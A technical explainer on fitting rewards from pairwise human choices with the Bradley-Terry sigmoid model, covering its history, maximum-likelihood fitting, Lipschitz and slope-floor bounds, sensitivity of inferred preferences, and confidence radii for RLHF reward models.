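# Learning rewards from pairwise human choices: the sigmoid link and the errors it passes to state values

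## From pairwise choices to rewards and plans

In reward learning from pairwise comparisons, people choose between two options at a time. A statistical model fitted to many of these choices gives each option a reward, a number representing how much people favour it. A planning algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The approach suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the techniques developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

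Fitting means looking for rewards that predict which of two options a person will pick. Planning uses the same rewards to work out how much better it is to be in one situation than in another, usually by adding or averaging many of them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this mismatch between the two uses may lead to suboptimal behaviour. Seeing how requires first going through the whole chain without errors.

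### Comparisons, reward gaps and the sigmoid

A comparison is one record of a person choosing between two options. The options may be answers to the same question, actions, states of the world, or trajectories (sequences of states and actions). If r_A and r_B are the rewards of options A and B, the reward gap is Δ = r_A − r_B. People are not perfectly consistent, and someone who mostly prefers A will sometimes pick B. So the gap fixes only the probability of the choice, through the sigmoid function σ:

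P(A over B) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

This assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73.1%, a gap of 2 gives 88.1% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), the chances of the two options add up to one.

The inverse of the sigmoid is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which turns a choice probability back into a reward gap. Suppose people chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 99 of 100. If those frequencies were the true probabilities, the gap between A and B would be ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.995 and the gap between B and C would be ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595. Raising the probability from 50% to 73% takes about one unit of reward, but raising it from 73% to 99% takes another 3.6, because the sigmoid flattens towards its ends. Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

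Adding one constant c to every reward changes no choice probability, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B and the probability depends on the gap alone. The comparisons therefore contain no zero point, and the analyst has to supply one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the usual conventions: set one option's reward to zero, or make all the rewards sum to zero. With r_B = 0 the rewards of A, B and C in the example are 0.995, 0 and −4.595. With a zero sum they are 2.195, 1.200 and −3.395. The gaps are the same either way. (Comparisons of whole trajectories can leave more than this constant open.)

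### Where the model comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the underlying model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). It describes an observer who compares weights, shades of grey or handwriting specimens and does not always give the same verdict on the same pair. Each look at a specimen produces an impression somewhere on a mental scale. The impressions scatter around a typical position, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone defined the scale so that the scatter is normal, and said that this was not a finding about minds. In the simplest version, the impressions of every specimen scatter equally, and the normal curve converts the proportion of times one specimen is chosen over another into the distance between them.

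The same model produces the sigmoid if the scatter follows not a normal curve but a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two versions usually give very similar fits in practice. However, they imply different reward gaps when one option is strongly preferred. In the example above, the gap between B and C is 4.6 times the gap between A and B under the sigmoid, and 3.8 times under the normal curve. The reward gap inferred from a 99% preference therefore depends partly on which curve the analyst chose.

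The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the sigmoid version first, in the late 1920s, as a way to rate chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces that work to taste testing, where judges tire quickly and find it easier to handle a few samples at a time; an example in the 1952 paper has two judges tasting roast pork from hogs on three diets. Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive strength w and wrote

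P(A over B) = w_A/(w_A + w_B)

Dividing the top and bottom of w_A/(w_A + w_B) by w_A gives 1/(1 + w_B/w_A). Setting r = ln w turns this into the sigmoid of the reward gap, r_A − r_B, so the two forms are the same model.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce gave a reason for choosing this formula over others. Luce's choice axiom requires that the odds between two options stay the same whichever other options are available. If p(i) is the probability of choosing option i from the full set, then the probability of choosing it from a smaller set is p(i) divided by the sum of p over the options in that set. When the smaller set has two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the full-set probabilities as the strengths. In the running example the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 268 to 99 to 1, so a person who obeyed the axiom and saw all three at once would pick A 72.8% of the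 time, B 26.9% and C 0.3%.

Hamilton and colleagues also give an earlier derivation, by the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, which instead requires log-odds to add along a chain. If A leads B by 0.995 and B leads C by 4.595, then A must lead C by 5.590, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C 99.6% of the time, even though nobody in the example compared the two. This is a strong assumption about people, but it reduces how much the model has to fit. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs but have only 999 independent gaps.

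### Fitting the rewards

A maximum likelihood fit is the set of rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Let c_ij be the number of times people chose option i over option j. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one sigmoid for each comparison, and its logarithm is a sum over the pairs:

ℓ(r) = Σ [c_ij ln σ(r_i − r_j) + c_ji ln σ(r_j − r_i)]

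*Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion* (2026) uses the same win-count form and notes that the optimisation is convex. A search that climbs uphill therefore cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. For the running example the sum has four terms:

ℓ = 73 ln σ(r_A − r_B) + 27 ln σ(r_B − r_A) + 99 ln σ(r_B − r_C) + 1 ln σ(r_C − r_B)

The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap between A and B therefore gives 73 − 100σ(r_A − r_B), which is zero when the sigmoid equals 0.73. For the other pair, the sigmoid must equal 0.99. So the fitted gaps are 0.995 and 4.595, the log-odds of the observed frequencies.

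The fit is exact here only because A, B and C form a chain with no loop. With more pairs than free gaps, the fit generally can't match every observed rate. Bradley describes a taste test of four versions of a product, in which tasters made 372 comparisons over five of the six possible pairs. They chose the second version over the first in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%, while the fitted strengths give 82.8%. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, yet the fit puts the third ahead with a probability of 62%, based only on how each did against the other two. Apart from rounding, the fit does reproduce each version's total number of wins. This holds in general because setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero makes the predicted wins of option i equal to its recorded wins.

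A finite estimate requires some disagreement in the data. Hamilton and colleagues cite a condition from 1957 that, however one splits the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other. The example meets this condition because C won one comparison. If B had won all 100, no finite gap would fit best, because widening it would always raise the likelihood.

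Few applications fit a separate reward for every option. Usually a list of measured features φ describes each option, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = θ·φ, with weights θ to fit. The reward gap is then θ·(φ_i − φ_j), and the model becomes

P(i over j) = σ(θ·x), with x = φ_i − φ_j

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs. The input x is the difference between the two options' features, the outcome is 1 if the person chose the first option, and the model has no intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall (1973) with making strength linear in features and Böckenholt (1988) with recasting the model as logistic regression. The one-reward-per-option fit is a special case, in which each option has a single feature that marks its identity. With three options,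 comparing A with B gives x = (1, −1, 0) and comparing B with C gives x = (0, 1, −1). The entries of x always sum to zero, so raising all three weights by the same amount leaves θ·x unchanged, which is why the rewards are determined only up to an additive constant. Any other feature on which the two options agree also drops out of θ·x, so if a feature never differs within a pair, the data hold no information about its weight.

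For language models, a neural network replaces the weighted sum. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design as a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training lowers the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons, which is the negative log-likelihood per comparison. Because the same network scores every answer, it also gives rewards to answers that no one has judged.

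### States, policies and values

Planning needs a description of what leads to what. The standard one is the Markov decision process. At each step the program is in some state s and takes an action; it receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there onward under a given policy:

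V(s) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

Here r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_1 the reward at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The value difference V(s) − V(s′) is how much better it is to be in state s than in state s′. If two actions earn the same immediate reward but one leads to s and the other to s′, the action leading to the higher-value state is better by γ times the size of this difference, whatever the overall level of V. Adding c to every reward raises each value by c(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the same amount for any two states with equally many steps ahead of them, so the missing zero point doesn't affect the value difference between such states.

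### Two ways of planning with a fitted reward

Controlling a robot or playing a game is a sequential decision problem. If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a program can compute the values exactly and pick, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value. Otherwise it learns by trial and error. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used trial and error with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers treated the summed reward of a clip as the reward of an option, fitted a neural network to the choices, and trained the policy on the network's output while collecting more comparisons. People judged less than 1%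 of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Because the comparisons don't determine the level of reward, the researchers shifted the fitted rewards to have a mean of zero.

Tuning a language model is a simpler problem on paper, with a single step. The state is the prompt, the action is a complete answer y, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over answers. Lambert gives the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then optimise the first model against the second by sampling answers and scoring them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one they started from, since the fitted reward is a less reliable guide to answers unlike those that people judged. The tuned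 model then maximises the average, over its own answers, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the reference π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The best policy is q(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)/Z, which weights each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, with Z making the probabilities sum to one. Substituting for r(y) turns the expression into β ln Z − β ln(π(y)/q(y)). The first term does not depend on π. The average of the second is −β times the divergence of π from q, which is at most zero and reaches zero only when π = q, so q is the optimum.

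Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equally often. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 72.8% of the time, B 26.9% and C 0.3%, the same shares that Luce's axiom implied for a person choosing among the three. Halving β squares the odds, so A rises to 88%, B falls to 12% and C falls to almost zero. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which dividing by Z cancels.

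### The value difference in the running example

Now let A, B and C be outcomes in a decision problem with two states. State s1 leads to A. State s2 leads to B or C with equal chance. The reward of the outcome counts at the first step and the process ends there, so discounting does not enter, and the values are V(s1) = r_A and V(s2) = (r_B + r_C)/2. Their difference depends only on the two fitted gaps:

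V(s1) − V(s2) = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C)/2 = 0.995 + 4.595/2 = 3.29

With no discounting on the way there, a planner with these rewards would give up 3 units of reward to reach s1 instead of s2, but not 3.5.

The value difference of 3.29 could not have come from a ranking of the three outcomes or from the choice probabilities alone. People would choose A over B 73% of the time, and the model predicts they would choose A over C 99.6% of the time, so A would beat a random draw from s2 in 86% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of only 1.84. The value difference is larger because values average rewards, and the sigmoid compresses large reward gaps into probabilities close to one. About 70% of the 3.29 comes from the gap between B and C, where people chose C once in a hundred comparisons.

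## How steep the sigmoid and its inverse are

In the running example, people chose B over C in 99 of 100 comparisons, which gave a reward gap of 4.595. If one more of those choices had gone to C, the gap would have been 3.892, a drop of 0.70. One changed choice between A and B, where the split was 73 to 27, would have moved their reward gap by only 0.05, because the sigmoid is steeper at smaller gaps.

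### The one-quarter bound

Differentiating σ(Δ) = (1 + e^(−Δ))^(−1) gives

σ′(Δ) = e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ))²

The right-hand side is the product of σ = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) and 1 − σ = e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If p is the choice probability at a given gap, the slope there is p(1 − p), which equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². The slope therefore peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2, which is at a gap of zero, and falls on both sides.

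The mean value theorem turns this into a statement about any two gaps x and y. Somewhere between them is a point c at which the slope of the curve equals the slope of the straight line joining the two points, so that σ(x) − σ(y) = σ′(c)(x − y). Since σ′(c) is at most 1/4,

|σ(x) − σ(y)| ≤ |x − y|/4

The sigmoid therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives this proof in full. No smaller constant would work, because the slope between two points approaches 1/4 as both approach zero. Far from zero, the bound is much larger than the actual change. Moving from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 raises the probability by 0.231, while moving from 4 to 5 raises it by 0.011, and the bound is 0.25 in both cases.

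Some models put a scale factor b inside the sigmoid, so that the choice probability is σ(bΔ). By the chain rule the slope is bσ′(bΔ), and the Lipschitz constant becomes b/4. The Elo system for rating chess players, for example, uses b = ln(10)/400, about 0.00576, so an error of 10 points in a rating difference changes the expected score by at most 0.014. The factor b only sets the unit of reward, since doubling b and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

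Some proofs bound the sigmoid's slope by 1 instead of 1/4. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) does so in a supplement, where the argument seems to need only some finite constant. The bound still holds but is four times looser than necessary. For the logarithm of the sigmoid, which appears in the log-likelihood that the fit maximises, 1 is the right constant, because the slope, 1 − σ, comes arbitrarily close to 1 when the gap is very negative.

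### Which way the quarter works

When someone predicts choices from fitted rewards, an error of e in the reward gap changes the predicted choice probability by at most e/4. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this bound to show that a reward model with accurate scores also gives accurate preference probabilities. If each score is within 0.2 of the truth, the gap between two answers is within 0.4 and the predicted probability is within 10 percentage points. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026) similarly bounds the error in the predicted probability that a customer buys nothing by one quarter of the sum of the errors in the fitted weights and in a second predictor.

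Learning rewards from choices requires inverting the sigmoid, because the data give an estimate of the probability and the fit has to recover the reward gap from it. Since the sigmoid's slope is at most one quarter, an error in the probability implies an error in the gap *at least* four times as large. This bound gives no upper limit on the reward error.

A ceiling has to come from the slope of the inverse. The log-odds is ln p − ln(1 − p), and its derivative is

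1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p))

The log-odds is the inverse of the sigmoid, so its slope, 1/(p(1 − p)), is the reciprocal of σ′. The slope is 4 at p = 0.5, 5.1 at 0.73, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The log-odds therefore has no Lipschitz constant over the whole range of probabilities.

It does have one if the probabilities stay away from the ends. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that when p and q both lie between δ and 1 − δ,

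|ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(q/(1−q))| ≤ |p − q|/(δ(1 − δ))

The proof again uses the mean value theorem, now with the largest slope of the log-odds on that interval. The paper uses the inequality to bound how far a reward model's average gap between two groups of answers can fall below the gap implied by the true preferences. With δ = 0.01, each percentage point of average error in the fitted probabilities can lower the model's average gap by up to 1.01 units of reward.

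Observed frequencies scatter less near 0% and 100% than near 50%, which partly offsets the steepness of the inverse sigmoid near the ends. In 100 comparisons, the standard error of a frequency is 5 percentage points when the true probability is 50% and about 1 point when it is 99%. Multiplying by the slopes of 4 and 101 gives standard errors of roughly 0.2 and 1.0 in the gap. The gap is therefore about 5 times less precise at 99% than at 50%, although the slope is about 25 times steeper. Errors that do not shrink near the ends, such as those from mislabelled comparisons or a fit stopped early, are still magnified about 25 times more at 99% than at 50%.

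### The slope floor

Expanding the square in 1/σ′(Δ) = e^Δ(1 + e^(−Δ))² gives a form that is easier to compute with:

1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

| Reward gap Δ | Choice probability | Slope σ′ | 1/σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 0.000045 | 22,028 |

For large gaps the last column is close to 1/(1 − p), the number of comparisons in which the less preferred option wins once on average. It wins about once in 149 comparisons at a gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. These rare wins are the only direct evidence of the gap's size.

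Any guarantee about fitted rewards therefore needs a limit on the gaps. Suppose that no gap exceeds D in size. The slope is the same at Δ and −Δ and falls as the gap grows, so it is smallest at the limit. This smallest value is the slope floor:

m = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D))

For any two gaps x and y between −D and D, the mean value theorem now gives a bound on each side:

m|x − y| ≤ |σ(x) − σ(y)| ≤ |x − y|/4

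Learning relies on the left half. Dividing by m shows that a probability error of ε corresponds to a gap error of at most ε/m. With D = 5, a probability error of one percentage point could mean a gap error of up to 1.5. The usual confidence radius for fitted parameters has m in the denominator, and the number of comparisons these guarantees require can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

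*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) states the two-sided inequality with 1/(3 + e^D) on the left, which is slightly smaller than m and simpler to write. This constant replaces 1/(1 + e^D)² from an earlier paper on RLHF. At D = 5, 1/m is about 150, while the reciprocal of the newer constant is about 151 and that of the older one is about 22,300. The older result was correct, but using it to measure how hard the problem is would overstate the difficulty by a factor of nearly 150.

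The value of 1/m also depends on whether a stated limit applies to rewards or to gaps. If every reward lies between 0 and 5, gaps can reach 5 and 1/m is 150. If every reward lies between −5 and 5, gaps can reach 10 and 1/m is 22,028.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use e^D in place of 1/m and call it crude. In their setting, the reward is the penalty coefficient β times a weighted sum of features. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector at most R, so gaps can reach 2βR. They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If R = 10 and β = 0.1, gaps can reach 2, and 1/m is about 9.5. Raising β to 1 would let gaps reach 20 and increase 1/m to about 485 million.

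An assumed limit can also enter the estimate itself. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that moves any observed frequency outside the range from σ(−D) to σ(D) to the nearer end of that range, then takes the log-odds. If the true probability lies within the range, the first step can't increase the error. Taking the log-odds then multiplies the remaining error by at most (1 + e^(−D))(1 + e^D), which is 1/m again. Moving the frequencies also keeps the estimate finite. If B had beaten C in all 100 comparisons and the analyst had set D = 5, the recorded 100% would become 99.33% and the estimated gap would be 5. That value would come from the analyst's assumption, since the data in this case show only that the gap is probably large.

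### When the two gaps have different limits

The slope floor applies one limit to both gaps. In a fit, one is the true gap and the other is the fitted gap, and their ranges may be quite different. People's preferences may be moderate, while an analyst who doesn't know this searches over a much wider set of rewards. Applying the wider limit to both gaps then makes the floor lower than necessary.

Kim and colleagues prove a sharper lower bound for this case. If x is at most D₁ in size, y is at most D₂, and D₁ is the smaller limit, then

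|σ(x) − σ(y)| ≥ |x − y| / (5.09 · max(D₂ − D₁, 1) · e^(D₁))

The exponential now contains only the smaller limit, and the larger one enters in proportion to how far it exceeds the smaller. Suppose y is positive; the negative case follows by symmetry. If y is below D₁ + 1, both gaps lie where the slope is at least σ′(D₁ + 1), which is at least 1/(5.09e^(D₁)), where 5.09 is 2 + e + e^(−1) rounded up. If y is larger, the line joining the points on the sigmoid at x and y is least steep when x = D₁. The sigmoid then rises by at least σ(D₁ + 1) − σ(D₁) over a distance of at most D₂ − D₁.

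Suppose true gaps stay within 1 and the fit may range up to 10. The sharper bound multiplies a probability error by about 125, whereas the slope floor at D = 10 would multiply it by 22,028. When the two limits are equal, the sharper bound is the worse of the two: at a common limit of 5, its factor is 755, against 150 for the slope floor. It becomes the better one when the limits differ by more than about two and a half units. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the bound, followed by a further step that repeatedly tightens the estimate, reduces the effect of allowing too wide a range from exponential to logarithmic, though the dependence on the *true* range remains exponential.

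The case where one gap is zero explains why the larger limit does so little damage. The line from the sigmoid's midpoint to its point at gap D has slope (σ(D) − 1/2)/D, which is about 0.05 at D = 10, over a thousand times the slope floor there. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this line and the tangent of slope 1/4 to bound the sigmoid between two straight lines. This lets it relate average rewards to average win rates in a group of people who disagree, because applying a linear function to an average gives the same result as averaging the function's values, which is not generally true of a curve. In learning, it is easy to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 0 using choices, but hard to tell it from a gap of 9, where the choice probability differs by only 0.00008.

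### Inferring one preference from two others

The same slopes govern what the fitted model predicts about pairs that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study three options i, j and k, where the data fix p_ik and p_kj, the probabilities of choosing i over k and k over j. Under the Bradley-Terry model the gaps add, so the odds multiply, and the remaining probability is

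p_ij = 1/(1 + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj)/(p_ik p_kj))

Its derivative with respect to p_ik is

p_kj(1 − p_kj)/(p_ik + p_kj − 2p_ik p_kj − 1)²

This equals p_ij(1 − p_ij) divided by p_ik(1 − p_ik). The log-odds first magnifies a change in p_ik into a change in the gap, and the sigmoid then shrinks that change when it converts the gap back to a probability. The prediction is sensitive when the magnification is large and the shrinking is slight, which happens when p_ik is close to 0 or 1 and p_ij is not.

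In the paper's example, the data specify p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02, which gives p_ij = 0.67 and a derivative of 22. Two training runs on these data end with p_ik at 0.9999 and 0.9801, each about 1% from the target. In the二 second run the odds are 49.3 to 1. Multiplying by 2/98 gives almost exactly even odds, so p_ij is 0.50. In the first run the odds are 9,999 to 1, and the same multiplication gives 204 to 1, so p_ij is about 0.995. The paper prints this last figure as 0.96, and later as 0.95, but its own formula gives 0.995. A difference of about 0.02 in p_ik therefore changes the predicted choice between i and j from even odds to near certainty of i.

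The general theorem is that this sensitivity has no upper limit: for any number M, some pair of probabilities makes the derivative exceed M. It also covers other curves whose slope tends to zero at both ends. Xu and Kankanhalli try to derive this property of the slope from smoothness and the limits of 0 and 1 alone, but these are not quite enough, because a smooth curve could keep rising in ever narrower and steeper steps. The sigmoid and the normal curve both have the property, so the gap in the proof affects neither.

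For the Bradley-Terry model, the paper calculates that the derivative exceeds 2 for 7.4% of all possible pairs (p_ik, p_kj) and exceeds 10 for 0.3%. These shares treat every pair of probabilities as equally likely, which won't be true of real data, so the conditions that produce a large derivative are more informative. A derivative above a given value M requires p_kj to be below 1/(1 + M) and p_ik to be near 1, or the mirror image of this. In the first case, i and j both beat k heavily and the data link them only through k, so two good options are being compared through a very poor one.

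The running example shows both cases. The prediction of 99.6% for A over C, inferred through B, is stable, because a small change in B's 99% win rate against C changes the prediction by only 0.37 times as much. If people had instead compared A with C and B with C, with A winning 99.6% of the time and B 99%, the model would infer the same 73% for A over B. But if A's win rate against C were 0.6 percentage points lower, at 99%, the model would infer 50%, and A would look no better than B.

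Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples, the second beat the third in a share that varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. The formula predicts that the first animal's chance against the third jumps from 0 to 84% in the first step. In the trained models, that chance swung from near 0 to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data, though some of the large shifts occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation may explain this. I take the results as evidence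 that abrupt shifts occur in trained models, but not as a close test of the formula.

The paper recommends either accepting this fragility, where strong preferences are worth modelling, or deliberately weakening those preferences. For planning, the problem is larger than it appears from the probabilities. In the example with 0.9999 and 0.9801, the inferred reward gap between i and j is 5.32 in one model and 0.005 in the other. A planner adds and averages these gaps without applying the final sigmoid, which reduced the magnification of the error from 101 to 22 at the specified values.

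## The confidence radius of a fitted preference model

Even if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a finite set of comparisons gives only an estimate of their choice probabilities. Someone who picks A over B with probability 0.73 might do so 68 times in one set of 100 comparisons and 77 times in another. This chance variation causes errors in the fitted rewards. A confidence radius bounds those errors by giving a distance from the fitted parameters within which the true parameters lie with a stated probability.

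### The standard error of one gap

Suppose people compare one pair n times and choose the first option k times. The loss at a candidate gap Δ is the negative log-likelihood per comparison:

ℓ(Δ) = −(k/n) ln σ(Δ) − (1 − k/n) ln σ(−Δ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is σ(Δ) − k/n. At the true gap, σ(Δ) equals the true probability p, so the derivative is p − k/n. This difference is noise with mean zero and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). Without it, the loss would have its minimum at the true gap. The noise gives the loss a slope there, which moves the minimum to one side.

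The distance it moves depends on the curvature of the loss, which is σ′(Δ), or p(1−p) at the true gap. A small tilt shifts the minimum by roughly the tilt divided by the curvature, so the standard error of the fitted gap is

√(p(1−p)/n) / (p(1−p)) = 1/√(n p(1−p))

Statisticians call np(1−p) the Fisher information about the gap. It is the expected curvature of the full log-likelihood and the variance of that log-likelihood's slope at the true gap. In the running example, using the observed frequencies for p, the information is 19.71 for the 100 comparisons of A with B and 0.99 for the 100 comparisons of B with C. The standard errors are 0.225 for the A–B gap of 0.995 and 1.005 for the B–C gap of 4.595.

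The estimate of the gap between B and C is less precise because, as p rises from 0.73 to 0.99, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of 4.5 while the curvature falls by a factor of 20. Measuring it as precisely as the gap between A and B would take about 1,990 comparisons instead of 100.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.6 to 1.4 for the first gap and 2.6 to 6.6 for the second. The second interval is unreliable because it rests on a single win for C and treats the curvature of the loss as constant. The loss gets flatter as the gap grows, so the data rule out small gaps more firmly than large ones. A standard alternative keeps every gap whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which gives 3.1 to 7.5 for the second gap.

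### Noise and curvature in many directions

With a linear reward θ·φ there are d weights to fit. Let x_i be the feature difference in comparison i, and let y_i be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss at the true weights θ* is

∇ℓ(θ*) = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − σ(θ*·x_i)) x_i

Each bracket has mean zero, so the gradient is again a sum of noise. The curvature is now a matrix, (1/n) Σ σ′(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ. If no gap between compared options exceeds D, every slope in that sum is at least the slope floor m, and in every direction the curvature is at least m times that of

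Σ_D = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ

Σ_D is the covariance matrix of the feature differences x_i, computed without subtracting their mean. Such a matrix Σ defines the length of a vector v as ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). When Σ = Σ_D, the squared length of an error v is the average of (v·x_i)² over the data, so the length is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs.

The weights within distance ρ of the fit, on this measure, form an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions where the compared options often differed, and wide where few comparisons were informative. If the compared options never differed in some feature, the ellipsoid extends without limit in that direction.

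Dividing noise by curvature now takes one extra step. Write e = θ̂ − θ* for the error of the fit θ̂. Moving from the true weights to the fit changes the gradient by the average curvature along the way times e, so

e·(∇ℓ(θ̂) − ∇ℓ(θ*)) ≥ m‖e‖²_Σ

The gradient at the fit is zero, which leaves −e·∇ℓ(θ*) on the left. (If a limit on the weights stops the fit short of the minimum, e·∇ℓ(θ̂) is zero or negative and the argument still works.) By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the left side is at most ‖e‖_Σ times the length of the gradient measured with the inverse matrix. Dividing through gives

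‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_(Σ⁻¹) / m

The inverse matrix rescales the noise so that each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4n) to the rescaled noise's average squared length. The typical bound is therefore about √(d/n)/(2m).

### Lemma 3.1 of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this argument into a guarantee. Their Lemma 3.1 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

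‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ))/(m²n) + λB² )

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure, and B is a known limit on the length of the true weight vector. The fit is restricted to weight vectors within that limit. C is a universal constant whose value the paper does not give, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The lemma assumes that the reward is exactly linear in known features, that choices are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the pairs do not depend on the recorded outcomes. It also requires the weights to sum to zero. When every option has its own reward, this fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to all the rewards without changing the choice probabilities.

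Adding λI keeps the ellipsoid finite when the data don't cover some direction, but it also adds the term λB² under the root. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + ln(1/δ))/(B²m²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. In a direction with no data, the lemma then limits the error to √2·C·B, which provides little information beyond the limit B that the analyst assumed. λ can be zero if Σ_D is invertible, or if every option has its own reward and the comparisons link all the options.

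The formula for m in the lemma needs a correction. Zhu and colleagues write γ for the slope floor and define it as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L is the largest length of a feature vector. Rewards then lie between −LB and LB, so the gap between two rewards can reach 2LB. The paper's proof of the lemma and its Theorem 4.2 both use 2LB, so the LB in the statement looks like a slip. At LB = 5, replacing LB with 2LB in the formula makes the radius 146 times larger and multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given radius by about 21,000.

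Theorem 4.2 covers the case where people rank K answers at once. The analyst splits each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fits them as if they were independent, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-tuned language model. The bound has the same form, but n counts rankings rather than pairs, because pairs from one ranking are not independent. Zhu and colleagues also analyse fitting whole rankings directly. Their finite-sample bound for that method is worse by a factor of K², which they attribute to a loose analysis. As the number of rankings grows, the errors of the direct fit approach a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by n. Splitting the rankings gives a larger variance. For K = 2 the two methods coincide, and the inverse Fisher information gives the standard errors above in matrix form.

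### Putting numbers into the lemma

An analyst can't compute the radius without a value for C. When Σ_D is invertible and λ = 0, the derivation above supplies one. The missing piece is a tail bound for the noise, and the inequality that Zhu and colleagues use for it (from Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2012) has explicit constants. Since y_i minus its probability always lies in an interval of length 1, the result is

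ρ = (1/(2m)) √( (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n ), with t = ln(1/δ)

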